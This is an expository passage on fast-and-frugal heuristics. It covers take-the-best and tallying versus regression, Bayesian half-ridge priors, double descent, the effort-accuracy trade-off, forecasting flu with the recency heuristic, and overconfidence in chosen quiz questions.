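Variance shrinks as the sample grows, so simple rules should predict better when data are scarce, and flexible methods should catch up later. A learning curve, which plots a method's accuracy against the size of its training sample, shows whether this happens.

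Chater, Oaksford and colleagues (2003), in *Fast, frugal, and rational*, drew such curves for the 83 German cities. They set take-the-best against four methods from psychology and machine learning:

- a nearest-neighbour method, which finds the known pair whose cue differences are most similar to those of the new pair and copies its answer;
- the generalized context model, in which all the known pairs vote and similar ones count for more;
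- a small neural network with nine inputs and two hidden units;
- C4.5, a standard program for building decision trees.

Pairing the 83 cities in both orders gave 83 × 82 = 6,806 comparisons. The researchers trained each method on varying shares of these and tested it on all 6,806. Take-the-best did better than the other methods when the share was small and almost as well when it was large. According to Gigerenzer and Brighton, more information and computation seemed to help once the share exceeded about 40%.

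Brighton objected that the test included the comparisons the methods had been trained on. When a method was trained on 90% of the comparisons, nine out of ten test questions had been in its training data, so a method that only memorised its examples would have scored very well. In 2006 he reran the test with cross-validation, which tested each method only on new comparisons. Take-the-best now beat all the other methods at every sample size, including CART, another tree-building method, which he had expected to do better. Gigerenzer and Brighton report that an analysis of 20 data sets generally showed the same pattern.

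Brighton is right about the test. Chater and colleagues also knew the danger of overfitting. They had found that extra adjustable parameters made the generalized context model slightly more accurate, but the gain disappeared when they tuned the parameters on some comparisons and tested them on others, so they left the parameters out. They also claimed less than the dispute suggests. They concluded that all the methods scored too similarly for the city task to distinguish them well, and that take-the-best's good score was not strong evidence that people use it.

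The corrected result for the cities doesn't hold everywhere. In one of the 20 data sets, on the sale prices of 22 houses, take-the-best beat regression after training on 20 comparisons but lost to it after 100, even though the test contained only new comparisons. Across the 63 data sets that Şimşek and Buckmann studied, logistic regression was a fraction of a point ahead once it was trained on half the objects. Chater and colleagues also cite simulations of the city task by Magnus Persson and Peter Juslin in which take-the-best lost on small samples to both a method based on remembered examples and ridge regression, a restrained form of regression.

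The tests also differ in what counts as a small sample. Chater and colleagues sampled comparisons at random, so even a tenth of them (about 680) included each city about 16 times. The earlier tests on the 20 data sets sampled objects instead, and evaluated the methods on objects outside the sample, which is harder.

### Heuristics as extreme priors

If a restrained form of regression can beat both ordinary regression and take-the-best, there may be a better option than either ignoring information or trusting it fully. *Heuristics as Bayesian inference under extreme priors* (Parpart, Jones and Love, 2018) develops this idea by treating heuristics as Bayesian models. A Bayesian model starts with a prior, which states how plausible each possible set of weights is before any cases are seen, and then revises it as cases come in. The data determine the result almost entirely when the prior is weak,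 but change little when it is strong.

#### From ridge regression to tallying

Ordinary regression chooses the weights w that make the squared errors on the known cases as small as possible. Ridge regression adds a penalty for large weights and minimises

(sum of squared errors) + θ × (sum of squared weights).

When θ is zero this is ordinary regression, and as θ grows the weights shrink towards zero. The penalty is equivalent to a normal prior centred on zero for each weight. If the prior has standard deviation η and the noise has variance σ², then θ = σ²/η², so a narrow prior means a heavy penalty.

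A heavy penalty doesn't produce tallying on its own. Suppose three uncorrelated cues each separate ten known pairs, and one cue is right on nine pairs while the other two are right on six each. Ordinary regression gives the good cue a weight of (9 − 1)/10 = 0.8 and each mediocre cue a weight of (6 − 4)/10 = 0.2. Ridge regression shrinks all three weights by the same factor, so the good cue always counts four times as much as a mediocre one.

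Parpart and colleagues therefore also assumed, as Robyn Dawes had for equal weights, that the person already knows which way each cue points. No weight can then be negative, and the prior becomes the right-hand half of the bell curve. They call this the half-ridge model.

The known cases shift the centre of the curve for each weight by about η²(R − W)/σ², where R and W are the numbers of pairs on which the cue was right and wrong. The width of the curve is about η, so halving η halves the width but cuts the shift to a quarter. As η shrinks, the shift becomes negligible compared with the width, and every cue is left with the same half of a bell curve, starting at zero, with an average of η√(2/π), or about 0.8η. The weights are then all equal, and their common size doesn't affect which option has the higher total, so the person is tallying.

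With σ = 1, the three cues in the example get these weights:

| Width of the prior, η | Good cue | Each mediocre cue | If both mediocre cues oppose the good one |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 0.81 | 0.34 | The good cue wins |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.32 | The good cue wins |
| 0.1 | 0.109 | 0.083 | The mediocre cues win |
| 0.01 | 0.0083 | 0.0080 | The mediocre cues win |

The weights in the first row differ a little from those of ordinary regression because the model rules out negative values. In the last row, the cues' records have almost no effect. Based on those records, the good cue should win, because its odds of being right are 9 to 1 and the combined odds for the other two are 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25 to 1. But a record of nine out of ten is not much evidence, and a person who expects cues to be about equally good has reason to discount it.

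#### From regression to take-the-best

The half-ridge model can't produce take-the-best, which needs a separate record for each cue, so Parpart and colleagues built a second model. It copies the outcome once for each cue and pairs each copy with a different cue. It predicts each copy from all the cues, and the prior penalises only the weights from cues not paired with that copy.

Without a prior, every copy gets the same prediction as in ordinary regression. With an infinitely strong prior, each copy's prediction depends only on its paired cue. That cue's weight is (R − W)/(R + W), where R and W are the numbers of right and wrong predictions it makes. This equals 2v − 1, where v is the cue's validity, so a cue with a validity of 0.9 gets a weight of 0.8. If the person decides by the copy with the largest absolute prediction, they are following the most valid cue that separates the options,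 which is take-the-best. If they count how many copies favour each option, they are tallying with cue directions learned from the data.

#### What the models in between achieved

Parpart and colleagues ran both models on the 20 data sets from the earlier contests, training them on 10, 20 or 115 comparisons and testing them on the rest. They repeated this 1,000 times for each training size and tried about 20 strengths of prior. The best half-ridge model lay between tallying and regression in all 20 data sets at every training size. The second model gave the same result for tallying, and usually for take-the-best.

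The heuristics still often beat ordinary regression. After 10 or 20 comparisons, take-the-best was ahead of regression in 18 of the 20 data sets, and tallying was ahead in 11. But when the researchers supplied the cue directions, tallying lost its advantage, and regression that respected the directions did better. This suggests that ordinary regression does worse than tallying on small samples largely because it gets some cue directions wrong. That fits the earlier finding that cue directions matter more to take-the-best than cue order.

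In all of these data sets, someone could have predicted better by giving the cue records some weight, though less than regression does. So Gigerenzer and Brighton went too far when they wrote that in a less-is-more effect "minds would not gain anything from relying on complex strategies", even if thinking took no effort. In general, if a Bayesian model has the correct prior, more data can't make its predictions worse on average, because it gives each piece of evidence the right weight. Someone who predicts better by ignoring evidence must have been giving it too much weight.

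The narrower claim that a heuristic can beat a particular rival still holds. Gigerenzer and Brighton define less-is-more as having a point beyond which more information or computation does harm, and moving from a prior of intermediate strength to ordinary regression does pass such a point. They also list ridge regression as an example of helpful bias. The two sides agree about the mathematics but disagree about whether to ignore information or discount it.

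A person who wants to discount information rather than ignore it has to decide by how much. Parpart and colleagues found the best strength of prior by comparing all the strengths on the test comparisons, so it is known only with hindsight. They acknowledge that it may differ between domains. Someone who estimates it from ten cases will sometimes get it wrong, which adds variance that tallying avoids. But accuracy peaked at roughly the same strength for 10, 20 and 115 comparisons, so someone with experience of similar problems could carry a suitable strength over to a new one.

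Another drawback of an infinitely strong prior is that no amount of evidence can correct it. A tallier who is wrong about which way a cue points will count it at full weight forever. In the half-ridge model, the same mistake does less harm because the cue's weight shrinks towards zero as contrary cases accumulate, although it can never become negative.

### Very large models

Dubova, Chandramouli and colleagues, in *Is Ockham’s razor losing its edge?* (2025), reject the idea of a general law that simpler models generalise better, although the polynomial example seems to support it. Gigerenzer is one of the paper's fifteen authors, so the objection doesn't come from opponents of fast-and-frugal heuristics.

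Dubova and colleagues distinguish two meanings of "simple model" in science. A simple model may have few components, such as variables or causes, or it may be tightly constrained, so that it can fit only a few patterns of data. When cue directions are known, tallying uses more components than take-the-best but is more tightly constrained, because it has no cue order to learn. Variance depends on constraint rather than the number of components, so a very frugal rule can still change from sample to sample.

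Constraints help when the assumptions behind them are right. If most new drugs do nothing, a researcher who assumes that an untested drug does nothing until there is evidence against this will usually predict well. The same assumption would probably mislead them about the side effects of aspirin, which has many known effects on the body. Dubova and colleagues also note that there is little evidence that complex models are better than models with a few important variables at predicting reoffending or the life outcomes of children in fragile families.

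Evidence against the general law comes from models with far more parameters than data points. One example fits polynomials of degree 1, 3, 20 and 1,000 to data generated by a cubic. The degree-3 curve predicts well and the degree-20 curve badly, as expected from the bias-variance account, but the degree-1,000 curve also predicts well. This pattern is called double descent because the error falls, rises and then falls again as the model grows. Bias falls throughout, while variance rises to a peak and then falls.

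A polynomial of degree 20 has 21 coefficients, so exactly one such curve passes through 21 observations, and it usually swings wildly between them. Infinitely many polynomials of degree 1,000 pass through the same points, and some of them are smooth. The fitting procedure determines which one is chosen, and common procedures favour well-behaved solutions. In linear models, for example, a standard choice among the perfect fits is the one with the smallest sum of squared weights, which is also the solution that ridge regression approaches as its penalty shrinks towards zero. The procedure therefore still favours small weights, even though the modeller did not specify that preference. Dubova and colleagues call this implicit regularisation.

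The number of parameters is thus a poor guide to variance, which weakens an argument Gigerenzer and Brighton made for a mind with many specialised heuristics. They wrote that a single general-purpose tool with many adjustable parameters was "likely to be unstable". But a very large model can be stable, and Dubova and colleagues think such models can extract reliable information even from few observations.

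We can learn little about this from the contests with take-the-best. The neural network that Chater and colleagues trained had about two dozen weights, and even a tenth of the comparisons gave it some 680 examples, so it was far below the size at which the error falls again. Dubova and colleagues review other people's findings and report no contest between very large models and heuristics.

They suggest combining the two by starting with a complex model and simplifying it afterwards. In several studies they cite, researchers trained a large model and then compressed it into a small one, which was as accurate as the large one and more accurate than a small model trained directly on the data. In another, psychologists fitted a complex model to about 40 million moral decisions from an online experiment and used it to improve simpler theories of moral judgement. The same could work for a heuristic,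 since a doctor can follow a tree with three questions even if choosing the questions took a large data set and a lot of computation.

Dubova and colleagues say it is still an open question how well very large models generalise to entirely new settings. Gigerenzer and Brighton suggest that simple heuristics suit a world in which the future may change in unforeseen ways. The bias-variance argument doesn't establish this, because it concerns new cases from the same environment as the old ones. Someone who tallies learns only which way the cues point, so they have less knowledge that can go out of date than someone who also learns the cues' weights. But if a cue starts to point the other way, nothing in the tallying rule would lead them to trust it less.

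## Whether heuristics give up accuracy to save effort

Ignoring information can improve prediction, but that may not be why people ignore it. An older explanation is that thinking takes time and effort, so people accept a somewhat worse answer that is easier to reach. *The Adaptive Decision Maker* (Payne, Bettman and Johnson, 1993) developed this idea into a theory that predicts which strategy people will use from how they balance effort against accuracy.

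### Counting the steps

Payne and colleagues measure effort by breaking each strategy into elementary steps, such as reading a value, comparing two values, adding and multiplying. A strategy with more steps requires more effort. Suppose a person has to choose between these two options.

| Cue | Weight | Option A | Option B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

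With take-the-best, the person reads and compares the two values on cue 1, finds a tie, then reads and compares the values on cue 2 and chooses B. With tallying, they read all eight values, add up each option's values and compare the totals. With the linear rule, they also read a weight for every value and multiply each value by its weight before adding.

| Rule | Reads | Multiplications | Additions | Comparisons | Total steps | Choice |
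|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take-the-best | 4 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 6 | B |
| Tallying | 8 | 0 | 6 | 1 | 15 | A, by 3 to 2 |
| Linear rule | 16 | 8 | 6 | 1 | 31 | A, by 10 to 9 |

Take-the-best needs 3 steps if the first cue separates the options and 12 if only the last one does. The other two rules always need 15 and 31 steps for a problem of this size. If the weights were 8, 4, 2 and 1, the step counts would stay the same, but the linear rule would choose B by 12 to 11. So the weights affect how often take-the-best agrees with the linear rule, but not how much work it saves.

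Some steps take longer than others. Bettman, Johnson and Payne (1988), in *A Componential Analysis of Cognitive Effort in Choice*, trained seven adults to follow six strategies exactly. A computer hid each piece of information in a box, and the boxes opened only if the person moved the mouse to them in the right order. From the response times, the researchers estimated that a read took 1.19 seconds, an addition 0.84, a multiplication 2.23 and a comparison only 0.09. These estimates accounted for 84% of the variation in response times, compared with 75% for a model that counted only the reads.

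By these figures, the example should take about 5 seconds with take-the-best, 15 with tallying and 42 with the linear rule. For two options and four cues, the participants actually averaged 15.8 seconds with equal weights, 33 with the linear rule and 17.7 with the lexicographic rule. In the lexicographic rule, which is closely related to take-the-best, a person chooses the option that is best on the most important attribute and goes on to the next attribute only if there is a tie.

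The lexicographic rule probably lost its advantage because participants had to work out every time which attribute was most important. With four attributes, this takes four reads and three comparisons, and after a tie they had to compare the remaining weights again. In the example above, this would raise take-the-best from 6 steps to 18, three more than tallying. Take-the-best saves a lot of effort only for someone who already knows the cue order.

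### Effort against accuracy

Payne, Bettman and Johnson (1986), in *Adaptive Strategy Selection in Decision Making*, simulated ten strategies on thousands of random problems with two, five or eight options and as many attributes. They defined a strategy's accuracy as

(value of the chosen option − value of a random option) ÷ (value of the best option − value of a random option),

where an option's value is its weighted total. The table gives the results for four of the strategies. In elimination by aspects, a person discards every option that falls below a cutoff on the most important attribute, then moves to the next attribute, until one option remains.

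| Strategy | Average steps | Accuracy, similar weights | Accuracy, very unequal weights | Similar weights, 50-step limit | Very unequal weights, 50-step limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear rule | 160 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| Equal weights | 85 | 0.89 | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.55 |
| Elimination by aspects | about 87 | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.49 | 0.65 |
| Lexicographic rule | 60 | 0.69 | 0.90 | 0.47 | 0.59 |

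This is the strongest case for the trade-off view. When the weights are very unequal, the linear rule is the most accurate and takes the most steps. Switching from it to the lexicographic rule saves more than 60% of the steps and loses a tenth of the accuracy. The equal-weights rule is less accurate than the lexicographic rule and takes more steps, so a person would have no reason to use it. When the weights are similar, the equal-weights rule is more accurate than the lexicographic rule, and a person has to decide whether the extra accuracy is worth 25 more steps.

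Accuracy also depends on which options the person sees. In the problems above, some options could be worse than another on every attribute. Removing these options cut the accuracy of the equal-weights rule from 0.89 to 0.41 when the attributes had similar weights, and from 0.67 to 0.27 when the weights were very unequal. The lexicographic rule's accuracy hardly changed. An estate agent creates this kind of problem by showing a buyer only houses that each have some advantage over every other house shown.

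This measure of accuracy treats the linear rule with the true weights as the right answer, so without a step limit no heuristic can score above 1. That makes sense for preferences, as when someone choosing a flat knows how much rent and daylight matter to them. But Gigerenzer's examples are about facts, such as which of two cities is larger. There, people must estimate the weights from past cases, and the linear rule can be wrong. Payne and colleagues' simulation can show how much accuracy a heuristic gives up, but not whether it would beat a linear rule with estimated weights.

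### Choosing under time pressure

With a limit of 50 steps, the linear rule's accuracy falls to 0.28 because the person has to stop before looking at all the options. Elimination by aspects was the best strategy or tied for best in three of the four environments simulated with this limit. It does well because the person quickly learns something about every option.

Payne and colleagues then tested whether people change strategy in the same way. Sixteen students at Duke University made 40 choices among four gambles, half of them with a limit of 15 seconds. In pilot tests, students without a limit had taken about 50 seconds per choice. The gambles had the same four possible outcomes with the same probabilities, but different payoffs. The students opened boxes on a screen to see the figures.

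| | No limit | 15 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Boxes opened per choice | 35.0 | 16.7 |
| Seconds per box | 0.67 | 0.49 |
| Share of time on the most probable outcome | 37% | 40% |
| Search pattern, from −1 (by attribute) to +1 (by option) | −0.22 | −0.28 |

The students worked faster, looked at less information and concentrated slightly more on the most probable outcome. They also moved towards comparing the gambles one outcome at a time, as a person using elimination by aspects would, but the change was small and only borderline significant. Ten other students who had 25 seconds also worked faster, but their search pattern didn't change. The researchers suggest that people under time pressure first speed up, then narrow their search, and change strategy only if that is not enough. This is plausible, but it rests on comparing two small experiments.

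The spread of the probabilities affected the search pattern more than the time limit did. In the first experiment, the search-pattern score averaged −0.12 when the four outcomes were about equally likely and −0.37 when one was much more likely than the rest. The probabilities act as weights, so their spread changes how accurate each strategy is but not how many steps it takes. The students therefore seem to have been trying to choose well, not only to save effort.

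In the first 20 choices, the students scored 0.33 with the time limit and 0.63 without it. In the last 20, they scored 0.63 with the limit and 0.61 without it, although they still opened only about half as many boxes under the limit. After some practice, they saved a lot of effort without measurably lowering their scores.

### Gigerenzer's objection

Gigerenzer and Brighton ask what a person should do if thinking took no effort. If people used heuristics only to save effort, they should then switch to the complex rule. But where a less-is-more effect holds, switching would make their predictions worse, so saved effort can't be the whole reason for using the simple rule in these cases.

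The belief that heuristics must be less accurate was common and largely untested. Gigerenzer and Brighton quote the decision theorists Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa, who wrote that relying on lexicographic rules would "rarely pass a test of reasonableness" but did not test this claim. Gigerenzer's group also at first expected take-the-best to be slightly less accurate than regression.

In the contest on 20 data sets, take-the-best predicted new cases better than regression while looking up fewer cues, which is enough to refute a general law that saving effort reduces accuracy. Neth and Gigerenzer (2015), in *Heuristics*, conclude that researchers have to test case by case whether a heuristic is less accurate. The evidence supports this claim, which is more modest than saying that heuristics are generally better. Regression matched take-the-best when both could use the original numbers, and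 a more complex rule that discounts the evidence by the right amount can do better than either.

The objection also leaves open why people use heuristics. Someone may follow take-the-best because it is easy, without knowing that regression would be less accurate. When there is a less-is-more effect, the rule's accuracy is enough to justify it, but the person may still be using it to save effort.

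### Heuristics as the best use of limited computation

Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, propose a theory that allows for both possibilities. They define the best heuristic for a person in a given situation as the one, among all those the person's brain can carry out, that maximises

E[u(result)] − E[cost(t, ρ, λ)].

E is the expected value, u(result) is how useful the resulting judgement or decision is, t is the time the heuristic takes, and ρ is the amount of mental resources it uses. λ is what those resources would be worth per unit of time if the person used them for something else.

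Suppose a right answer earns $1. The linear rule is right 80% of the time and take-the-best 75%, but the linear rule takes 30 seconds longer. Spending the extra 30 seconds earns 5 cents on average, or $6 an hour. Someone who could earn more than that elsewhere should use take-the-best. If a right answer earned $100, the threshold would be $600 an hour. If take-the-best were the more accurate rule, it would be the better choice even for someone whose time was worth nothing.

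People can also think for too long. Lieder and Griffiths report that when people judge whether more dots on a screen are moving left or right, they collect more evidence than would earn them the most points per second.

Gigerenzer has long rejected a similar approach called optimisation under constraints. The economist George Stigler described it in 1961 for a shopper who keeps comparing prices until visiting another shop would cost more than it is likely to save. Gigerenzer and Brighton object that such theories can't explain less-is-more effects, because in them more information is always better apart from its cost.

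Gigerenzer adds that nobody can find the best course of action without a full list of what might happen. The statistician Leonard Savage called a situation with such a list a small world, and thought it "ridiculous" to apply expected utility theory elsewhere. A lottery is a small world, but launching a new product is not. Even a well-defined problem can be too large to solve. A traveller who wants the shortest round trip through 61 towns has more possible routes to compare than the usual estimate of the number of atoms in the universe.

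A shopper who wanted to find the best moment to stop would also have to work out the likely value of every further visit, which takes more thought than visiting the shops.

Lieder and Griffiths's theory avoids this last problem because people don't have to solve its formula while making a decision. Lieder and Griffiths think evolution and learning have usually found a good heuristic, and researchers use the formula to work out which one. The formula's cost term also includes the effort of thinking, so a simple heuristic almost always scores better than calculating the best stopping point. The theory compares heuristics by their results, so it doesn't assume that more information is better.

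The small-world problem is harder to avoid, because an expected value requires probabilities. Lieder and Griffiths acknowledge that the real world is too uncertain for this calculation, and they offer a second formula that averages over the environments a person might be in, given what they have learned so far. But someone still has to specify which environments are possible and how likely each one is. If nobody can, the "best" heuristic is best only in the researcher's model. Lieder and Griffiths present the theory as a tool for building models of the mind, not as a standard for judging people, and say it is too early to know how close people come to the optimum.

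### Sorting the cases

A heuristic that saves effort can lose accuracy, keep it or gain it.

| Accuracy | Where to expect it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Lower | Many past cases, a stable environment, and later cues that together outweigh the first | Equal weights in Payne and colleagues' simulation when the true weights were very unequal |
| About the same | A first cue that outweighs the rest, or options where most cues agree | Take-the-best with the German cities |
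| Higher | Few past cases and an outcome that is hard to predict | Take-the-best after seeing seven objects, at least five points ahead of its rivals |

The result also depends on which strategies are compared. Gigerenzer and Sturm (2012), in *How (far) can rationality be naturalized?*, say that tallying works best when cues overlap little, while Gigerenzer and Brighton say that it works best when cues correlate. They are probably comparing tallying with different strategies. Correlated cues make it hard for regression to estimate separate weights, which helps tallying in comparison. But they also help take-the-best, because the later cues mostly repeat the first. In the same environment, tallying could therefore do better than regression and worse than take-the-best.

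A person who knows that the true weights are noncompensatory and the cues are yes/no can use take-the-best without losing accuracy relative to the linear rule. Otherwise, the only way to find out whether the heuristic loses accuracy is to try both rules on new cases and compare their accuracy alone. If a learning curve shows the complex rule gaining steadily on the heuristic as the number of past cases grows, the heuristic will probably be less accurate in the long run.

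Telling the three results apart takes many cases because the rules usually agree. Suppose two rules disagree on 10% of cases and one is three percentage points more accurate overall. That difference would need to hold over about 430 independent cases to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. A one-point difference would need about 3,800. Few people keep records of that many decisions, so someone who says that their rule of thumb loses no accuracy usually can't know this.

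A small irregularity can move a heuristic from one row of the table to another. Suppose that it is m points more accurate than its rival on regular cases and L points less accurate on irregular ones. It breaks even when the share of irregular cases is

m / (m + L).

Suppose the heuristic's lead on regular cases, m, is 3 points, about the size of take-the-best's lead over regression, and it trails by 30 points on irregular cases. The two rules are then equally accurate when 3/33, or about 9%, of cases are irregular. If they tie on regular cases, m is zero and any irregular case puts the heuristic behind.

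The loss may still be too small to matter. If 2% of cases are irregular and the heuristic is 30 percentage points less accurate on them, it loses 0.6 points overall. If a right answer earns $1 and the heuristic saves half a minute, the extra time spent on the more accurate rule would earn 72 cents an hour, and hardly anyone should use it. If a right answer earns $1,000, the extra time would earn $720 an hour, and most people should.

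An irregularity can also favour the heuristic. If the importance of the cues changes over time but their directions stay the same, tallying could become more accurate than a linear rule with outdated weights.

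## How small irregularities in the environment produce errors

The break-even share of irregular cases, m / (m + L), assumes that all errors are equally bad and that the share stays constant. But errors on irregular cases are often worse than other errors, and irregular cases can become more common because the environment has changed or because somebody profits from producing them.

### The fact that nobody looks up

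In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl described a formula that predicts whether a professor will go to the cinema on a given evening. It works well until the professor breaks a leg. Anyone who hears about the injury knows that the professor will stay at home, but the formula does not take it into account.

A person who stops at the first useful cue can miss the broken leg even if it is on their list of cues. If the first cue is the day of the week and today is the professor's usual cinema day, they predict a trip to the cinema without checking whether the professor's leg is broken.

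Suppose such a quick rule is right on 95% of ordinary cases and always wrong on exceptions, which make up 2% of all cases. A slower rule is right on 90% of both kinds. The table shows the results for 10,000 cases.

| | Quick rule | Slower rule |
|---|---|---|
| Errors on the 9,800 ordinary cases | 490 | 980 |
| Errors on the 200 exceptions | 200 | 20 |
| Accuracy | 93.1% | 90% |
| Loss if every error costs 1 | 690 | 1,000 |
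| Loss if an error on an exception costs 100 | 20,490 | 2,980 |

If an error on an exception causes 100 times the loss of an ordinary error, exceptions account for 98% of the quick rule's loss. The slower rule is better once an error on an exception causes about 2.7 times the loss of an ordinary error. If it causes 100 times the loss, the slower rule is better even when only one case in 1,800 is an exception.

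A trial run may not reveal the problem. Someone who tests the quick rule on 100 cases has a 13% chance of meeting no exceptions. On average, two errors will come from exceptions and about five will be ordinary, for an accuracy of around 93%.

More computation doesn't help if a rare exception, such as a broken leg, is missing from the data. If it is recorded but occurs in only two of 100 past cases, a regression has to estimate its weight from those two. Decision-tree programs commonly don't create a branch for so few cases. Unless the user specifies how serious each kind of error is, these methods treat a missed exception like any other error.

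Take-the-best does rather well here if the person knows about the exception. A cue that is always right when it applies has a validity of 1, so it comes first in the search however rarely it applies. The national capital cue came first for the German cities, for example, although it separated only 2% of pairs. But there can be many exceptions, since the professor might also be ill, abroad or in mourning, and a rule that checks for 50 such things before the day of the week is no longer frugal.

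People can recognise an exception they have never met before because they understand how things work, such as how a broken leg limits what someone can do. Letting them overrule a formula can therefore prevent some errors, but Dawes, David Faust and Meehl warned in 1989 that clinicians who are free to do so find too many exceptions. Suppose a formula makes 690 errors in 10,000 cases, including errors on all 200 real exceptions. If a person catches all 200 but also wrongly sees an exception in 5% of the ordinary cases, errors rise to 931 and accuracy falls from 93.1% to 90.7%. Overruling the formula is then worse if all errors are equally serious, but better if a missed exception is 100 times as serious as any other error, because the weighted total of errors falls from 20,490 to 931.

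### This week's flu figure

An irregularity can also affect every case at once, as when a disease starts to spread at an unusual time of year. In 2009 Google engineers published Google Flu Trends, a method for estimating the share of American doctor visits that are for flu-like illness. They chose 45 search queries out of 50 million to use in the method. Its estimates had a correlation of 0.97 with the official figures for 2007–08, which the engineers had not used to build it.

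Google Flu Trends then missed the swine flu of 2009, because flu in the training data came in winter and swine flu came in summer. The engineers increased the number of variables to about 160. Between August 2011 and September 2013 the new version overestimated flu in 100 of 108 weeks, sometimes by more than half. Google closed the service in 2015 after two more revisions.

In *Transparent modeling of influenza incidence*, Katsikopoulos, Şimşek and colleagues (2022) compared Google Flu Trends with a rule they call the recency heuristic, which predicts that this week's figure will equal last week's. The table gives the average error from March 2007 to August 2015 in percentage points.

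| Method | Average error |
|---|---|
| Last week's figure | 0.20 |
| Google Flu Trends | 0.38 |
| The figure from the same time in the previous year | 0.73 |

When the health authorities' original figures are used instead of their later revisions, the error is 0.24 for a regression on last week's figure, 0.27 for the heuristic and 0.42 for Google. The researchers attribute Google's errors to the summer outbreak and to healthy people searching out of curiosity when the news covered flu. Using many search terms gave little protection, since a news story can increase searches for many of them at once.

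#### Steep rises and turning points

The heuristic's error always equals the change since last week. The table shows an invented epidemic and a second rule, which assumes the latest change will repeat.

| Week | Actual figure | Error of repeating last week's figure | Error of repeating last week's change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.2 | −0.7 | −0.2 |
| 4 | 3.2 | −1.0 | −0.3 |
| 5 | 4.2 | −1.0 | 0 |
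| 6 (peak) | 4.6 | −0.4 | +0.6 |
| 7 | 4.2 | +0.4 | +0.8 |
| 8 | 3.2 | +1.0 | +0.6 |
| 9 | 2.2 | +1.0 | 0 |

Someone who forecasts by repeating last week's figure is too low throughout the rise and too high throughout the fall. They come closest around the peak, but they never forecast a turn, because they always forecast no change. Someone who forecasts by repeating last week's change does well during the rise and the fall but overshoots at the peak.

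*Reply to commentaries on "Transparent modelling of influenza incidence"* (Katsikopoulos, Şimşek and colleagues, 2022) tests rules that add some fraction of the latest change, from none to all of it, to last week's report. The best fraction lowered the average error only from about 0.20 to 0.17. Noise probably explains part of why the improvement was so small. If each report misses the true level by an independent error with variance σ², repeating last week's report in a steady period gives an error variance of 2σ², because both last week's report and the new one contain errors. Adding the full latest change raises it to 6σ².

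Castle (2021), in *Commentary on “Transparent modelling of influenza incidence”*, explains why the heuristic of repeating last week's figure copes with a sudden shift. If the average level jumps by d, a forecaster whose model uses the old average will be wrong by about d every week until they notice. The heuristic is wrong by d only once, because the next forecast starts from the new level.

Repeating last week's figure doubles the error variance in every ordinary week. Suppose that the level jumps by d once a year and the forecaster with the model needs eight weeks to notice. Over the year, repeating last week's figure gives the smaller squared error if 7d² is greater than 52σ², so the jump must be more than about 2.7 times the usual scatter, σ. For smaller jumps, the model does better even though its user is slow to correct it.

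Castle also points out that the heuristic can't forecast an epidemic that is growing exponentially. If cases grow by 50% a week, its forecast is a third too low for next week and only a fifth of the true figure four weeks ahead. Hospitals need forecasts most when cases are growing this fast, and Moss, in *Commentary on “Transparent modeling of influenza incidence”*, considers one week's notice too short for planning.

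#### Better rivals

Google Flu Trends was easy to beat because it did not use the latest official figures until its last revision in 2014. Kandula and Shaman (2019), in *Reappraising the utility of Google Flu Trends*, fed its estimates and the official figures from the previous three weeks into a machine-learning method. This cut the squared error by 44% overall and by 80% in 2012–13, one of Google's worst seasons. The corrected estimates were also closer to the final figures than the first official reports were. *Adaptive nowcasting of influenza outbreaks using Google searches* similarly found that adding Google's data to past flu levels reduced errors on new weeks by 16% to 53%. Someone with both last week's figure and the search data should therefore use both.

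Ben Taieb and Taylor, in *Commentary on "Transparent modelling of influenza incidence"*, object that Katsikopoulos and colleagues tested only one series of figures and gave no range of uncertainty. The FluSight contest, which the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention has supported since 2013, meets both objections. Teams forecast flu in every state with uncertainty ranges, and the organisers compare the forecasts with a baseline that repeats the latest figure. In *Evaluation of FluSight influenza forecasting in the 2021–22 and 2022–23 seasons*, Mathis, Webber and colleagues (2024) report that six of 23 models beat the baseline in the first season and 12 of 18 in the second, and that a combination of all the forecasts beat it in both.

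Good complex methods beat the simple rule, though many complex methods do not, and they also forecast poorly when conditions change quickly. Flu rose steeply in the autumn of 2022. In the worst week, the combined forecast's 95% ranges for the following week contained only 29% of the actual figures. For forecasts four weeks ahead, the lowest share was 15%.

Complex methods also tend to miss turns. For the 2024–25 contest, Redman and Mullany (2026), in *Data-driven forecasting of Flu, RSV, and COVID-19 related outcomes*, entered a method that projects the pattern in recent figures forward. It did well early and late in the season, but overshot the peak so badly that it finished behind the baseline. *Evaluation of short-term multi-target respiratory forecasts over winter 2024-25 in England* found that models with flat predictions did well around the flu peak, while one that extrapolated a curve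 did worst. The best entry in the American contest of 2023–24, described in *Flusion* (2024), followed the rise, peak and decline better than the baseline. But in many northern states flu rose to a second peak, and there the entry typically forecast a continued decline.

### Questions that somebody has chosen

Even when the environment stays the same, the cases a person meets can stop being typical of it. In 1991 Gigerenzer, Ulrich Hoffrage and Heinz Kleinbölting used this idea to explain overconfidence, one of the best-known biases. In a typical experiment, people answer two-option quiz questions and say how sure they are of each answer. Of the answers they feel 80% sure about, fewer than 80% are right.

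Gigerenzer and his co-authors suggested that a person who doesn't know the answer uses a cue and reports its validity as their confidence. If cities with a top-league football team are larger in 80% of pairs, they pick the city with the team and say 80%. This estimate is sound for pairs drawn at random. But people who write quizzes like surprising answers, so they pick too many pairs in which the city with the team is the smaller one.

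Even a mild preference for surprises has a large effect. Suppose that a cue has a validity v and the quiz writer is k times as likely to include a pair in which it misleads. The share of questions on which the cue is right is then

v / (v + k(1 − v)).

With v = 0.8, accuracy falls to 67% if the quiz writer is twice as likely to choose each misleading pair as each pair the cue gets right, and to 50% if the writer is four times as likely. Quiz takers still feel 80% sure, because the cue is right 80% of the time outside the quiz.

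In the experiment, participants compared every pair from 25 West German cities drawn at random from those with more than 100,000 inhabitants. They got about 72% right and were 71% sure on average. On a set of general-knowledge questions, they got 53% right and were 67% sure. Gigerenzer adds that overconfidence also disappears when researchers ask people how many of their last ten answers were right, instead of how sure they are of one answer.

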